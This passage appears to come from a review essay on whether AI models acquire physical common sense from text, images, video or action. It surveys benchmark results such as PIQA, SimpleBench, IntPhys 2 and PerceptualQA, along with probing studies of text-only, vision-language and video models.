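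Other problems can raise scores without any gain in physical knowledge. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) finds that grammar mistakes in the wrong options make PIQA easier. A model that has learned to prefer well-written sentences can rule out an option by its grammar, even if it lacks the physical knowledge needed to answer the question.

Another concern is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. OpenAI found that 29% of the PIQA questions overlapped with GPT-3's training data, partly because that data included web pages that had inspired the question writers. GPT-3 scored about three points lower on the questions without overlap. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, although it could memorise much less, so OpenAI suspected that the questions without overlap were harder. The risk of contamination is greater for later models because PIQA's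 training and development questions and their answers have been public since its release.

Pavlick raises a different problem with tests of this kind. They usually compare a text-only model with people, who differ from it in many ways besides being able to see, so when the model does worse, it is unclear whether images would have helped. High scores are easier to interpret. If a text-only model answers a question correctly, and neither memorization nor a flaw in the question explains it, text was enough for that question.

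### Looking inside text-only models

A model that had learned something more general than individual physical facts should use some of the same components for questions about floating, breaking and melting, whereas one that had only memorised the facts might store each separately. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for shared components in six text-only models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters.

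The study used 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Two of the nine physical tasks came from earlier tests of everyday knowledge, with questions such as whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack. The other seven were about whether things float or sink, bounce or break, dissolve or settle, absorb or reflect light, move fast or slowly, stand firm or topple, and melt or freeze.

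Each question came in two versions with opposite answers. In one pair, a glass lamp shade falls from a counter onto a tile floor, and a player serves a racquetball hard against a wall. The lamp shade breaks and the ball bounces. On average, the models got both versions right for 81% of the physical pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

The researchers ran both versions through a model and recorded the activation of each neuron, which is the number that the neuron passes on. They then gave each neuron a score:

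(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the lamp shade than to the ball, and this difference affects the model's choice between "breaks" and "bounces". For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons that supported the right answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

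Next, they tested whether neurons chosen on one task mattered for another. For example, they could give the model the lamp shade question and replace the activations of the neurons that scored highest on floating and sinking with those neurons' values for the racquetball. If the model then answered "bounces", the neurons were also involved in judging what breaks.

Replacing neurons from one physical task lowered accuracy on the other physical tasks by an average of 16.0 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points on the language, formal and social tasks. After these replacements, the models still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong physical conclusions. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the researchers found that the neurons for language were distinct from those for reasoning, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not distinct from one another.

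This is good evidence that training on text alone produces components that a model uses across different physical questions. But the 16-point drop overstates how much the models depend on them, because the replacement values came from a scenario with the opposite outcome and so pushed the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, these replacements lowered physical accuracy by 14.9 points. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their average values lowered it by only 1.8 points, and setting them to zero lowered it by 3.7.

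The tasks also can't show what the components compute. A model could correctly predict that a "hollow rubber duck" floats and a "heavy iron chain" sinks by associating materials and adjectives with outcomes. Han and colleagues checked that similar wording did not account for the overlap between tasks, but neurons that store these associations could produce the same results as neurons that work out what will happen.

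### Textbook physics

Models now do very well on written physics problems that require several steps of calculation. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six collections of such problems on which leading models seemed to do badly. For each answer marked wrong, the physicists determined whether the model, the grading program or the question was at fault.

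Only 19 of the 308 apparent errors were the model's. In one problem, three identical balls sit on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. The model gave the tension in the rope as *P*/(3√6), where *P* is the weight of a ball. This equals the official answer, √6*P*/18, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

After the physicists corrected the grading and repaired or removed the faulty questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored between 90% and 95% on the three collections drawn from existing exercises and examinations, and between 79% and 88% on three harder collections written by experts. The scores before and after correction cover somewhat different questions, so the increases do not show exactly how much the faults had lowered the model's scores.

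These results show that models can do textbook physics, which is different from common sense. In the rope problem, the solver knows from the start that the balls are identical, that friction doesn't matter and that the weight is *P*, and only has to choose the right equations and solve them. Someone piling oranges in a bowl has none of this information and does no calculation, but can usually see when the top one is about to roll off.

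Textbooks explain the laws of physics in full, with thousands of worked examples, because students don't already know them. Writers assume their readers already know everyday physics, so they have less reason to explain it. A model could therefore be excellent at textbook physics and poor at everyday physics, the reverse of most people.

### Trick questions

Critics of the view that text is enough can point to everyday questions that models get wrong and most people get right. SimpleBench, which the YouTube channel AI Explained introduced in 2024, is a well-known collection of more than 200 such questions, each with six answer options. In one, someone frying an egg puts four ice cubes into the pan in the first minute, five in the second, an unknown number in the third and none in the fourth, for an average of five a minute. The question is how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end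 of the third minute.

In one SimpleBench question about ice cubes in a hot pan, the arithmetic gives 20, but the answer is zero because the ice melts. In 2024, people averaged 83.7% on the benchmark and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. Correcting for guessing among six options lowers those scores to 80% and 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025, or 72% after correction, so models had closed most of the gap within about a year. The benchmark also includes social questions and word puzzles, so the total score doesn't measure physical common sense alone.

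Defenders of text can reply that these failures come from misreading the question. A model that answers 20 will usually answer correctly when asked directly whether an ice cube can survive a minute in a pan hot enough to fry an egg. It has the physical knowledge but treats the original question as arithmetic, because questions with numbers and averages nearly always are.

Models make similar mistakes in physics problems they clearly have the knowledge to solve. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about light passing through two slits in which GPT-5.6-Sol used a wavelength that the question excluded in all four attempts, although the rest of its working was correct.

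The reply is good if the dispute is about what facts a model can learn from text, but less convincing as a defence of the model's common sense. People who read about the frying pan think of melting without prompting, and using knowledge when it matters is part of having common sense. A fairer test would put the same physical question to a model both directly and inside a distracting story. If the model failed only in the story, the problem would be in noticing what matters. Experiments with invented physical laws instead test whether a model can reason about a world that its training text never described.

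Whichever explanation is right, models trained on images had the early failures too. In 2024 GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on images as well as text, scored 17.8% on SimpleBench, while the text-only Llama 3.1 405B scored 23.0%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that training on images does harm, but that training clearly hadn't been enough for GPT-4o to take the melting ice into account.

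### Text scores from models that have seen pictures

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, including the three main models in the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When one of them answers a written question correctly, the images may have helped, so the answer can't show that text alone was enough. The best evidence that text is enough comes from older text-only models, such as Unicorn and the six that Han and colleagues studied.

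Those models learned a good deal from text about what floats, breaks or melts, but their results don't establish whether they would have learned it sooner or with less data from pictures.

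## The view that models must learn from motion and action

Researchers who hold the third view doubt that captioned photographs would have helped those models much. One photograph may show a glass near the edge of a table and another may show broken glass on the floor, but neither shows the bump and the fall that connect them. If a model's loss depends only on the caption, training does little to make it infer what happened in between. A model trained to predict how a video continues can learn from the fall. If it predicts that a tipping glass will stay on the table, its error on the next few frames will be large, whether or not anyone described the fall. Reporting bias matters less for video, because a camera also records the ordinary things around whatever its owner wanted to film.

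Some supporters think that watching isn't enough either. An observer may notice that glasses near the edge of a table fall more often, but the cause might be careless people, who both leave glasses there and knock into tables. A learner that can act can push a glass near the edge, then move it back from the edge, push just as hard, and see what changes. This is also good practice for answering counterfactual questions.

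A 1963 experiment on kittens lends this idea some support. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten in each pair walk around while a carriage moved the other along a matching path, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that had walked learned to put out their paws properly as they approached a surface. However, the experiment tested the use of sight to guide movement, which is a different skill from predicting what objects will do.

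### Learning from a simulated home

In *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) built a model with one part for physics and another for language. The physical part learned from THOR, a simulated house in which a robot can carry out 20 kinds of action on 125 kinds of object. THOR describes each object by 42 attributes, such as its size, its temperature and whether it is broken. A scripted program performed tasks in the house, and the researchers took 280,000 transitions from the record. Each transition records an action and the attributes of one or two objects before and after it.

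The physical part is a small neural network with 17 million parameters. It turns each object's attributes into one vector and the action into another, then combines them to predict each object's attributes after the action. If the robot heats a pan with an egg in it, the network should predict that the egg becomes hot and cooked but otherwise stays the same.

The language part is a text-only model with 117 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia and books. To connect it to the physical part, the researchers trained it further on 500 transitions that people had described in English. It learned to turn a sentence such as "The robot throws the vase" into the kind of vector the physical part uses for actions. The physical part then predicts what happens to the vase.

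The test used 1,000 new transitions, and a prediction counted only if every attribute of an object was right. PIGLeT scored 81.1%. T5, a text-only model with 11 billion parameters, scored 64.2%, and predicting that nothing changes scored 25.5%. Most of PIGLeT's lead came from 30 kinds of object that the researchers had kept out of the 500 described examples. PIGLeT scored 80.2% on these objects and T5 scored 59.1%. The scores on the other objects were 83.8% for PIGLeT and 79.5% for T5.

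The comparison with T5 was uneven because T5 trained on the 500 described examples but not on the 280,000 transitions. Those transitions are lists of attributes, so the researchers could have written them out as text and trained T5 on them too. PIGLeT's result therefore shows that a model can learn things from records of actions and their results that T5 had not learned from ordinary text, but it leaves open whether a text-only model could learn them from the same records. PIGLeT also received no images, and a script chose all the actions, so its training was closer to watching than to acting.

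Reading also helped PIGLeT. Zellers and colleagues retrained the language part after removing every sentence that mentioned any of the 30 kinds of object. The new version correctly predicted what would happen to mugs 80% of the time, even though the language part had never read the word "mug" in its general training. Across all 30 kinds, however, it scored about seven points lower than the original.

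### Giving a language model a simulator

A language model may not need to learn physics if it can use a program that computes it. Liu, Wei and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 in *Mind's Eye* (2022). When they asked which of two baseballs dropped from the same height would land first, GPT-3 chose the heavier one, a mistake people often make too.

In their system, a separate model first turns the question into a scene file for the physics simulator MuJoCo. If one ball is described only as heavier, the file sets the masses to 10 and 1. MuJoCo runs the scene, and a program turns the result into a written hint, for example that the two baseballs take the same time to reach the ground. GPT-3 then answers the question with the hint in its prompt.

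The researchers tested this on 39 kinds of school textbook-style question, about things such as sleds, slopes and colliding marbles. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 38.2% without hints and 84.2% with them. It scored 39.6% when the hints deliberately gave the wrong result, so the gain depended on the simulation being right.

MuJoCo had also produced the official answers to the test, so a correct hint nearly revealed the answer. The simulator supplied the physical knowledge, and GPT-3 only had to apply the hint. Lack of physical experience does not fully explain GPT-3's low score, because a version of the same size that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions scored 68.6% without any simulation.

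Everyday questions are also harder to simulate. The researchers had written a template for each of the 39 kinds of question, so they had already decided what each simulation needed to include. For the bumped glass, a person or program would have to decide that the overhang matters and estimate how hard the bump was. More recent systems try to automate parts of this work. *PhysMind* (2026) rebuilds the scene in a video as a simulation and runs it to answer questions. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) adds notes to the raw record of a simulation, and these notes improved language models' physical reasoning in several simulated environments.

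### Measuring surprise

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists use violation-of-expectation tests. A baby watches two similar scenes in which a ball rolls behind a screen. In one the ball comes out the other side, and in the other, which is impossible, it never does. If babies look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign that the babies expected the ball to go on existing.

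Researchers can give a similar test to any model that predicts video, by measuring how wrong its predictions are. V-JEPA, which Meta developed, is the best-known example. Its training program hides part of a video clip, usually a large block of the picture for the clip's whole length, and the model has to predict what is missing. It doesn't predict the missing pixels. A network called the encoder turns video into vectors, known as a representation, and a second network called the predictor estimates the vectors for the hidden part from the visible part. Training reduces the error

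‖*p*(*f*(visible part)) − *f*′(hidden part)‖₁

where *f* is the encoder, *p* is the predictor, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The second encoder, *f*′, is a slowly updated average of *f*. Using it helps to prevent a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every video the same vector, which would make prediction perfect and useless.

Predicting a representation lets the model ignore unpredictable details. In a video of a ball rolling under a tree, a model that predicts pixels has to guess where every leaf will move. V-JEPA predicts representations, so its encoder can leave out the leaves and still represent the ball.

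After training, researchers show V-JEPA the first frames of a test video and have it predict the representation of the frames that follow. The difference between this prediction and the representation of the real frames is the surprise score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average error is 0.37 in a video where a ball reappears and 0.42 in one where it vanishes. The model counts as having identified the impossible video because its error there was larger. The test requires no words and no training on impossible events.

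### What V-JEPA learned

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA on pairs of possible and impossible videos from three collections. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel-lab. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 96%, 32% and 24%.

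VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned representation is enough for a model to acquire some intuitive physics, without built-in concepts such as "object".

The comparison with the language models is less clear than the one with VideoMAEv2. The language models produce only text, so the researchers couldn't compute a surprise score for them and instead showed each model both videos and asked which was impossible. A model might have detected the vanishing ball and still given the wrong answer.

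A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct tutorial videos, repeated many times, got over 70% of pairs right for every property the researchers considered in IntPhys. The type of footage mattered more than the amount. A version trained on about 200,000 short clips of hand movements, such as someone throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance. Those clips add up to a comparable amount of video and are full of motion and action, so the result is some evidence against the idea that models learn physics from motion.

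V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape, and on GRASP it scored 98% on whether supported objects stay up. But it did not reliably beat untrained networks on solidity and collision. This matters because much of everyday cause and effect depends on collisions, such as a glass breaking when it hits the floor. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, that the model may process too few frames a second, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact.

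*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2024) tested multimodal language models such as Video-ChatGPT and Video-LLaMA on eight physical principles. It used 16 tests, each with 128 videos of physically possible events and 128 of impossible ones. Every model scored 50% or less, no better than guessing, while people averaged 80%. An earlier stage of the benchmark checks whether a model can see a ball's colour or the direction it rolls. The models had some success with colours and shapes but were unreliable even on those, so they may have failed the physics tests partly because they misperceived the scenes.

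### A harder version of the test

V-JEPA had nearly solved IntPhys, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder version, *IntPhys 2*, with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay out of view for longer. Its 1,416 videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick. The ball then either rolls straight on, which is possible only if the path is clear, or bounces aside, which is possible only if the brick is there. A model therefore can't succeed by preferring one kind of movement.

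The table gives accuracy in percent. Chance is 50% throughout. The answers to the held-out videos are not public.

| Model | How it learned | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicting representations | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | Predicting representations | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Filling in pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
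| Cosmos-4B | Predicting future video | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multimodal language model | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Multimodal language model | 55.8 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | Multimodal language model | | 52.3 | 49.1 |

Even these low scores on the main set overstate the models' ability, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. V-JEPA's large lead on IntPhys disappears on IntPhys 2, where Gemini 2.5 Flash does about as well as V-JEPA 2.

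Cosmos complicates the earlier conclusion about pixels. Bordes and colleagues group it with pixel-predicting models because it predicts a compressed form of video designed for rebuilding the picture, yet it scored 85.4% on the original IntPhys. Unlike VideoMAEv2, Cosmos was trained directly to predict the future, so VideoMAEv2's failure may have had more to do with its training task than with predicting pixels.

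A low score on IntPhys 2 has several possible explanations. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so a ball may stay hidden until it is no longer in the model's input, and the model then can't predict that it will reappear. Memory is probably not the only problem, because the models also did badly with fixed cameras. The language models were also sensitive to wording, and some did much better answering "yes" or "no" than "1" or "0". All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is an outdated guide to what the best models can do.

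### Reading physics from inside a model

A model may contain information that its predictions and answers don't reveal. To look for it, researchers often use a linear probe. They run videos through a trained model without changing it, and record the numbers *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on that one of its layers produces. They then use videos labelled "possible" or "impossible" to find weights for the formula

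score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

so that possible videos score above zero and impossible ones below. If the formula also works on new videos, that layer contains information about physical plausibility in a form that is easy to read.

A model may never use the information that a probe extracts from it. Probes also learn from labelled answers, while V-JEPA's surprise score uses none, so their accuracies are not comparable.

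Two studies from June 2026 used probes to compare V-JEPA with video generators, which make a video by removing random noise step by step and are not trained to judge what is physically possible. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran this process backwards on videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, turning each video into noise and recording the generator's internal states along the way. Linear probes on the generator WAN classified 81.3% of single videos correctly on average, against 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Two other generators also beat V-JEPA 2.

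The same study offers evidence that the blocks where probes best read information can differ from the blocks where the model uses it. WAN has 30 blocks of layers, and probes worked best around block 22. But when the researchers added noise to one block at a time while WAN was generating a video, noise in the early blocks reduced the video's plausibility the most. They measured plausibility with their own probes, so the finding depends on those probes being accurate on generated video.

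In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used IntPhys 2 with a stricter rule. In each set of four, both possible videos had to score above both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six. With linear probes, the generator LTX-Video scored 49.7% and the original V-JEPA 48.4%. With a more powerful probe that takes account of how the video changes over time, V-JEPA rose to 64.7% and LTX-Video fell slightly to 48.4%, while VideoMAE, which learns by filling in pixels, scored highest at 73.9%.

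So the ranking depends on the probe, and no training method ranks first with every probe. The test had only 51 sets of videos, so each set counts for about two points and the smaller differences are unreliable. Still, these scores are well above chance on a benchmark where surprise scores and direct questions had detected almost no physical knowledge. Either the models contain physical information that those methods miss, or the probes learned something specific to the benchmark from their 604 labelled training videos.

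In November 2026, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) examined models that generate human movement and compute an estimate of the finished movement at every step. Their internal layers seemed to contain more information about balance and flight than this estimate did, but the difference almost vanished once Ghorbani tuned the probes equally well for both. The clearest exception was how fast a jumping body falls, which the layers of one model predicted somewhat better than the estimate did early in generation.

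Ghorbani also rechecked a result about WAN. Esmati and colleagues had found that a linear probe could not recover any information about plausibility from the compressed video that WAN takes as input, and inferred that the generator constructs this information itself. Ghorbani calculated how much each small area of the compressed video changes between frames. A linear probe on those numbers picked out the impossible video in 78% of IntPhys pairs, so the information was already in the input.

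This result also affects how to interpret IntPhys. If a measure of local change can identify most of the impossible videos, some of them may be detectable from an abrupt flicker or jump. V-JEPA scored much higher, at 98%, without labelled examples, but part of its success may come from detecting sudden changes rather than from predicting that objects persist.

### Generated video and robot control

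Video generators still often produce output that breaks the laws of physics. In November 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ranked 16 of them as world models, using 1,113 test items. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026), Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32 points. Closed models averaged 48.7 points and open ones 30.3. The Academy identified physical laws, cause and effect, and reasoning about forces among the main weaknesses.

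These rankings are good evidence that learning to produce realistic video doesn't by itself make a model reliable about physics. They are weaker evidence about what the model has learned, because it may represent a falling object correctly and still draw the fall badly. The total score of 53.32 combines 14 abilities, so it is not the share of videos that obey physics.

The Academy also ranked 30 models on questions about understanding and acting in physical surroundings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 75 points. On average, the models scored 83.8 on scientific understanding but 37.8 on short-term memory. This fits the suspicion that models score low on tests like IntPhys 2 partly because they forget hidden objects.

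The top three models in that ranking were all general-purpose, while RynnBrain1.1, a model designed for robotics, came 18th with 49.5 points. This suggests that a model can reason well about physical surroundings without being specialised for it, though answering questions is not the same as controlling a robot. The Academy tested robot control separately, 智东西 reports. Pi0.5 came first of ten models on 98 simulated tasks, with 59.83 points, and InternVLA-A1.5 came first of ten on 50 tasks with real robots, with 66.56.

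Robot control scores don't measure physical common sense directly. A model may correctly predict that a cup will tip and still fail because it mistimes the hand's movement. It may also succeed without predicting far ahead, if it can push the cup a little, check the cup's new position, and push again.

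## Comparing finished models on questions asked in words

Researchers who think text leaves out obvious facts expect image-trained models to answer written questions better than text-only models. Those who think text is enough expect little difference. Those who stress motion and action expect training on still images to help with questions about how things look, but not with questions about what happens.

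The easiest way to check whether training on images improves physical common sense is to give the same written questions to an existing vision-language model and the text-only model it was built from. Researchers have done this since at least 2021. The models in the early comparisons are long obsolete, but the results show which kinds of knowledge improve.

### Household problems

In 2021 Yun and colleagues tried two early vision-language models on PIQA, the test of household goals and solutions. VisualBERT had learned from captioned photographs, and VideoBERT from about 300,000 YouTube cooking videos and transcripts of their speech. For each model, the researchers trained a text-only version of the same size on the same captions or transcripts.

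They then trained a small classifier to choose between the two solutions using each model's internal representations. In the most favourable setup, which also retrained the model's top layer, VisualBERT scored 61.7% and its twin 58.6%, while VideoBERT scored 63.7% and its twin 62.4%. In the other setups, VisualBERT and VideoBERT scored between 0.4 points lower and 2.3 points higher than their twins.

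The gains were larger when the two solutions differed by only one or two words, so that the answer depended on a single object or material. But the researchers read through the errors and found no consistent pattern, even in the cooking questions, where VideoBERT should have had its biggest advantage. The text-only version of VideoBERT also scored one to two and a half points higher than ordinary BERT, so training on cooking text helped more than adding cooking video did. In a plot of how the two versions of VideoBERT represented the word "glass" in different sentences, neither separated small from large or thin from thick.

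VideoBERT is a weak test of the idea that models learn from motion, because it replaces each second and a half of video with one item from a fixed list of visual "words". This must lose most of the movement.

### How things look

Training on images made a much bigger difference to questions about appearance. Zhang and colleagues built a test called ViComTe from people's labels for photographs. Its questions cover the usual colour, shape or material of an object, and which of two objects is larger. They compared BERT with Oscar, a vision-language model based on BERT. All the questions were in words, and the researchers tuned the wording for each model.

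Oscar named the right colour for 67.9% of objects and BERT for 47.4%. Oscar also led by 66.2% to 45.2% on material and by 81.3% to 76.1% on shape. Their scores on size were within two points of each other. A photograph shows colour directly, but how big an object looks in it depends on how far away the camera was.

Oscar had trained on some of the same labelled photographs that supplied the answers. To check whether this explained its lead, the researchers also tested CLIP, which had trained on unrelated web images. With the same kind of classifier added to each model, CLIP scored 63.8% on colour, Oscar 63.1% and BERT 51.4%, so training on those photographs was probably not the main reason for Oscar's lead.

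But the captions were part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues trained another BERT from scratch on Oscar's captions, without the pictures. Its answers about colour matched people's judgments better than ordinary BERT's did, but less well than Oscar's.

Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, found that captions and similar text could account for nearly all of the advantage. They tested four vision-language models and four versions of BERT on the colours of 109 objects and on 6,541 properties that people had listed for everyday things, such as that a cherry has a stalk. A vision-language model did best on colours, followed by a BERT trained further on captions and written questions about pictures. That BERT also nearly matched the best vision-language model on the listed properties, and overall the two kinds of model did not differ significantly.

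The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gaps between Oscar and a BERT trained on Wikipedia and books, whereas Hagström and Johansson's strongest text-only models had been trained on descriptions of pictures. The vision-language models in the second study may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained with pictures but tested without them. The researchers had to remove LXMERT's visual component before it could answer without pictures.

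### Weight, temperature and hardness

A photograph shows a banana's color but not its weight, so *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds of property. Its benchmark, VEC, covers five properties people can see and three they learn partly by touching and lifting things. A typical question is whether a wooden spoon is heavier than a toaster.

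The table shows accuracy in percent, with chance at 50%. OPT-175B is a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, and BLIP is a vision-language model whose text encoder has 138 million parameters. The last two columns show small models that the researchers trained from scratch on the same captions, one without the pictures and one with them.

| Property | OPT-175B, text only | BLIP, text and images | Small OPT, captions only | Small CLIP, captions and images |
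|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 83.1 | 82.6 | 65.2 | 68.2 |
| Material | 85.5 | 80.7 | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| Shape | 65.7 | 84.9 | 51.3 | 67.2 |
| Size | 59.2 | 76.0 | 50.5 | 62.6 |
| Height | 55.8 | 69.8 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Mass | 50.2 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| Temperature | 59.8 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 64.8 |
| Hardness | 57.3 | 56.9 | 50.0 | 62.2 |

The large text-only model matched BLIP on colour and beat it on material. Li and colleagues think this is because people often write phrases such as "red apple", which put the property next to the object. BLIP led by 34 points on mass. Weight isn't visible, but pictures give clues to it by showing what kind of thing an object is and often what is next to it. When the researchers gave CLIP frames from a video of ice heating in a pan, it rated the later frames as more like "a hot object".

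The researchers had to question the two kinds of model differently, and the method probably made the text-only models look worse than they were. These results may therefore overstate how much models learn about physical properties from images. For OPT, the researchers wrote two sentences, such as "The water is colder than the frying oil" and the same sentence with "hotter", and counted the more probable one as the model's answer. The smallest standard OPT model scored exactly 50% on mass with every wording. This suggests that it gave the same word the higher probability whatever the objects were, so the score is weak evidence of what it knows about weight.

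The researchers tested CLIP by checking which object's description was closer to the model's representation of "a photo of a heavy object". They also tried "light-weight" and reported only the better result, which makes CLIP look better. One version of CLIP scored 65% with "heavy" and 36% with "light-weight", apparently because it associated the second phrase with lamps and pale colours.

Text-only models also improved with some help. After training on 16 example questions, BERT rose from 50% to 65% on mass, still well below BLIP's 84%. The image-trained models probably did learn something about weight from images, but less than the table suggests.

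### Objects and events

Yang and Silberer (2022), in *Are Visual-Linguistic Models Commonsense Knowledge Bases?*, came closer to testing the difference between knowing that a toaster is heavier than a spoon and knowing what happens when one lands on the other. They sorted 13,259 three-choice questions into ten types of everyday knowledge. They compared BERT with UNITER, which starts from BERT and is trained further on captioned web images. They also trained BERT further on the captions alone.

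| Type of knowledge | Example | BERT | BERT with captions | UNITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Furry animals have millions of hairs | 62.8 | 68.4 | 70.9 |
| Location | A document folder is in a file drawer | 52.4 | 63.7 | 61.5 |
| Qualities | A wet floor is slippery | 68.1 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Uses | A fork is for picking up food | 72.4 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| Order of events | A haircut requires finding a barber | 53.7 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
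| Categories and related meanings | To recruit is to enlist | 71.2 | 62.0 | 59.8 |

UNITER gained eight or nine points on parts and locations, which are visible in photographs. Training on captions alone produced a slightly larger gain on location. UNITER gained nothing on the order of events, and Yang and Silberer suggest this is because it learned from separate pictures rather than video. Its training mostly rewarded it for matching words to regions of a picture, which it could do without learning how the objects affect one another.

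This pattern explains much of the disagreement between the early studies. Image-trained models scored much higher on questions about an object's colour or parts, at least compared with models that had not read captions. The gains were small on PIQA, where the questions are about whether a plan will work. VEC is a partial exception, but its questions are about lasting properties of objects, not what those properties cause. There is also less evidence about events than about appearance, because haircuts and barbers have little to do with physics.

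### The PerceptualQA comparison

In October 2025 Yang and colleagues (a different Yang) published a comparison of larger and more recent models. They tested 30 models in all, 16 on word meanings and 24 on PerceptualQA, a set of 1,400 written four-option questions, with some tested on both.

PerceptualQA covers sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. Its questions include which fruit has the roughest skin and whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Some visual questions require imagining how a shape would look folded or turned, or judging whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. The researchers wanted questions that people could answer from experience but would seldom have read about.

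The researchers drafted candidate questions with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but discarded most of these and wrote most of the final set by hand. Each model answered every question twice, with the options in a different order each time. Seven graduate students answered a quarter of the questions and averaged 86%.

Four of the text-only models had a vision-language counterpart built on the same or nearly the same model. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

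| Text-only model | Vision-language model | All questions | Visual | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 38.25 → 41.64 | 32.60 → 35.25 | 52.38 → 57.63 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 42.96 → 45.64 | 31.40 → 35.90 | 71.88 → 70.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 49.36 → 51.00 | 39.85 → 41.70 | 73.13 → 74.25 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 62.32 → 63.89 | 52.75 → 54.45 | 86.25 → 87.50 |

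The average gain is 2.32 points, or about 3 after correction for guessing. That is small compared with the 22-point gap between the best of these eight models and the students. With 1,400 questions, any one pair could easily gain about 1.6 points by luck, though all four pairs are less likely to improve by luck.

Scores on visual questions rose by 2.7 points on average, against 1.4 for the other senses, as expected if the pictures were responsible. But the largest single gain in the table is Vicuna's rise of more than five points on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, which photographs don't record.

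Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the highest score of the 24 models on the visual questions, at 61.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which can both take images, scored 60.0% and 59.5%. The developers of these models don't publish enough about their training to show why. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

The test of word meanings showed even less benefit. It checks whether a model represents a word as more similar to its synonym than to its opposite, for example "dry" as closer to "waterless" than to "wet". In each of the four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the two scores differed by less than a point. The original BERT scored highest of all the models, with 72.2%, while VisualBERT scored 64.2%.

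Training on written questions had a much larger effect than training on images. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on 1,120 of the PerceptualQA questions, and its score on the remaining 280 rose from 58% to 79%. It scored 100% on questions about shades of colour, where the students had scored 66%, so it had probably learned how the question writers classified shades as well as something about colour. Similar training did not improve three smaller Qwen2 models, but the researchers used a lighter method on them.

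Yang and colleagues conclude that current ways of training on images do little to improve this kind of knowledge. That is a fair reading of the scores, but PerceptualQA tests sensory knowledge and barely covers cause and effect. Its questions are about how rough, loud or sweet things are and how shapes look when rotated. None of its sample questions is about whether something will fall, spill or break.

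### Knowing a fact and using it

Training on images might also help a model use what it already knows. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, tested this with knowledge of categories, such as the fact that dogs are mammals. They turned labelled photographs into written scene descriptions and asked models questions about the scenes. A description might mention a dog on a yellow surfboard, and the question might be whether the scene contains any mammals. A model got credit only if it also correctly answered four matching questions about wrong categories, such as fruit.

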